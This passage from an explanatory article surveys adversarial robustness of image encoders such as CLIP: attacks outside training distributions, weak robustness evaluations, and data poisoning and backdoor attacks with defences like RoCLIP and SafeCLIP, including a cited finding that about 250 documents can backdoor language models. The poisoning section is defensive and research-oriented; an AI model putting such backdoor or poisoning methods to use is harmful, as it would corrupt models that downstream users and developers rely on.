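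Later work suggests that robust networks still differ from people in ways this test does not measure. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network was, for example, more than 90% sure that the result was a cat. They then measured how many dimensions these images spread across:

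$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction j. Images that vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in others have d = 20.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. For CLIP, d was over 135,000 out of 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave nearly the same result as a real prompt. Across 18 networks, those with lower d tended to be more robust, but even the most robust had a far higher d than real photographs.

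Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires lowering d. The correlation is consistent with that, but it would also appear if robust training lowered d as a side effect. The measure also depends on the random starting images, which already vary in every dimension. The finding that networks classify noise as cats with high confidence is more convincing than the exact number of dimensions.

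### Attacks that training did not include

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the image changes allowed during training. Larger changes of the same kind do more damage as they grow, even to ΔLLaVA, the chatbot built on ΔCLIP. AdvXL's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carried over only partly to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

Stickers and other patches are very different from the attacks used in pretraining. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image, but it can change every pixel it covers from black to white. The ℓ2 norm of that change is about 87, compared with 6.1 for changing every value in the image by 4/255. There seems to be no published test of AdvXL or ΔCLIP against patches.

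Misleading text may be even harder to deal with. If someone sticks a label reading "bus" on a car, the letters are clearly visible, and training on captions encourages a model to use them. ΔCLIP kept most of CLIP's ability to read text in photographs, so it may well have kept this weakness too. Making an encoder ignore text would be a poor remedy, since many products need that ability.

Changes in colour and pattern can also fool a model without hiding the object. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only hue and saturation cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with semi-transparent geometric masks over half of the pictures. The networks generalised to new mask patterns but not to new mask colours. On an easier task with ten classes, six people classified over 93% of masked pictures correctly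 at every opacity tested.

These masks did not adapt to the network, and the training was a short fine-tuning run, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about adversarial pretraining. But it does show that training on one kind of change can have a narrow benefit.

### How weak tests overstate robustness

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples. A large difference between scores under different attacks is a warning sign. For well-trained robust networks on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40-step PGD gives scores only about one point higher than AutoAttack. But in the 2026 tests in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, TGA-ZSR was one of the best methods for making CLIP robust under ten-step PGD and had almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples, as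 it did with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, so an unusual defence also needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

Strong attacks are slow to run, which is one reason people use weak ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a quick robustness check that uses no attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and measures how well the large gradients match the edges in the picture, on the theory that robust models are sensitive mainly to real structure. Ranking 14 models took 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a single model.

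Across 38 models, the check ranked about 84% of pairs in the same order as attacks did, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to choose which models to test with attacks, but the check can't replace those tests because it misorders the remaining pairs and doesn't estimate robust accuracy.

### Poisoned training data

All the attacks described so far alter an image after the model has been trained. In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful examples in the training data instead. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular image, for example by pairing a photograph of a deer with captions about trucks. A backdoor makes it misclassify any image that contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square.

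Adversarial pretraining does not address false captions in the dataset, because it trains the encoder to match each attacked image to its caption. If the caption is false, the encoder may learn the false match more robustly.

CLIP-style training is especially vulnerable to poisoning because it uses unchecked web data. Targeted poisoning can work with 0.0001% of the training pairs and a backdoor with 0.01%, compared with around 1% for supervised models. For CLIP's 400 million pairs, that is 400 and 40,000 pairs. Using a larger dataset may not reduce the risk. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. It is unclear whether this also holds for image encoders.

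*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which breaks up poisoned image-caption pairs during pretraining. In every third epoch, RoCLIP ignores each image's own caption and trains the image to match the most similar caption in a changing pool of random captions. A normal picture of a deer usually gets another caption about deer. A deer picture poisoned with a caption about trucks rarely gets another truck caption, because the many ordinary deer pictures pull it towards captions about deer. RoCLIP also crops and recolours the images and varies the wording of the captions.

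In a test on a million image-caption pairs, RoCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% (from 15 of 16 target images to two). The success rate of backdoor attacks fell from 78% to zero. Training took about 6% longer. In a smaller test, the image and caption changes alone cut targeted poisoning success from 75% to 12.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from this simple step.

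SafeCLIP, which the same team presented in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the caption matching altogether. It works in four steps:

1. For five epochs, train the image and text encoders separately, so that similar images group together and so do similar captions.
2. Run the CLIP loss once over all pairs at a very low learning rate, so that the two groupings begin to line up.
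3. Put the pairs whose image and caption match best into a safe set, and the rest into a risky set.
4. Train with the CLIP loss on the safe set only, keep training the two encoders separately on the risky set, and enlarge the safe set a little after each epoch.

The second step has to be brief. In one experiment, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set after one pass, and 6.8% did after two. With no pass, the figure was 12.3%, because the model had not yet learned which captions matched their images.

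The table gives attack success rates from the SafeCLIP paper in per cent, followed by the change in zero-shot accuracy averaged over ten datasets.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, CC3M | 93.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted poisoning, Visual Genome | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Backdoor with a visible patch, CC3M | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor with a faint pattern, Visual Genome | 90.3 | 9.6 | 5 |
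| Change in zero-shot accuracy (points) | – | −9.7 | +0.9 |

RoCLIP loses much more accuracy here than in its own paper, partly because the team replaced captions every second epoch to resist heavier poisoning. RoCLIP also trained for half as many epochs as SafeCLIP, so the comparison somewhat favours SafeCLIP.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later attack that used more carefully chosen captions, succeeded 71% of the time against RoCLIP and 64% against SafeCLIP. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCLIP also put over 70% of the clean image-caption pairs in the risky set when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. That paper's own method, which compares parts of each image with individual words, cut attack success to zero in most tests, but the *ToxicTextCLIP* experiments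 did not include it.

Developers can instead filter the data before training. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that images with a backdoor trigger have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings. A standard outlier detector can use this to clean a dataset of millions of image-text pairs in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. They also found an apparently accidental backdoor in CC3M, a popular public dataset, and in a released OpenCLIP model, so developers have a reason to check their data even if nobody is attacking them.

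RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were developed on at most about three million image-text pairs, and nobody seems to have combined either with adversarial pretraining. Nobody has yet demonstrated a web-scale encoder that resists both data poisoning and adversarial perturbations.

### Do leading laboratories pretrain adversarially?

No leading laboratory appears to use adversarial pretraining for its released general-purpose encoders. None of the published training recipes for DINOv3, SigLIP 2, TIPSv2 and C-RADIOv4 includes adversarial training. The recipes for AdvXL and ΔCLIP do, but these are research models.

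The laboratories do not seem to have published their reasons for leaving adversarial training out of pretraining, but compute is an obvious one. SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion examples, and using a three-step attack throughout would have roughly tripled the compute. Adversarial training could also lower scores on the clean-image benchmarks that developers use to compare encoders, and those benchmarks do not measure the added robustness. The laboratory would pay for the extra compute and risk the lower scores, while much of the benefit would go to other companies that build on its encoder.
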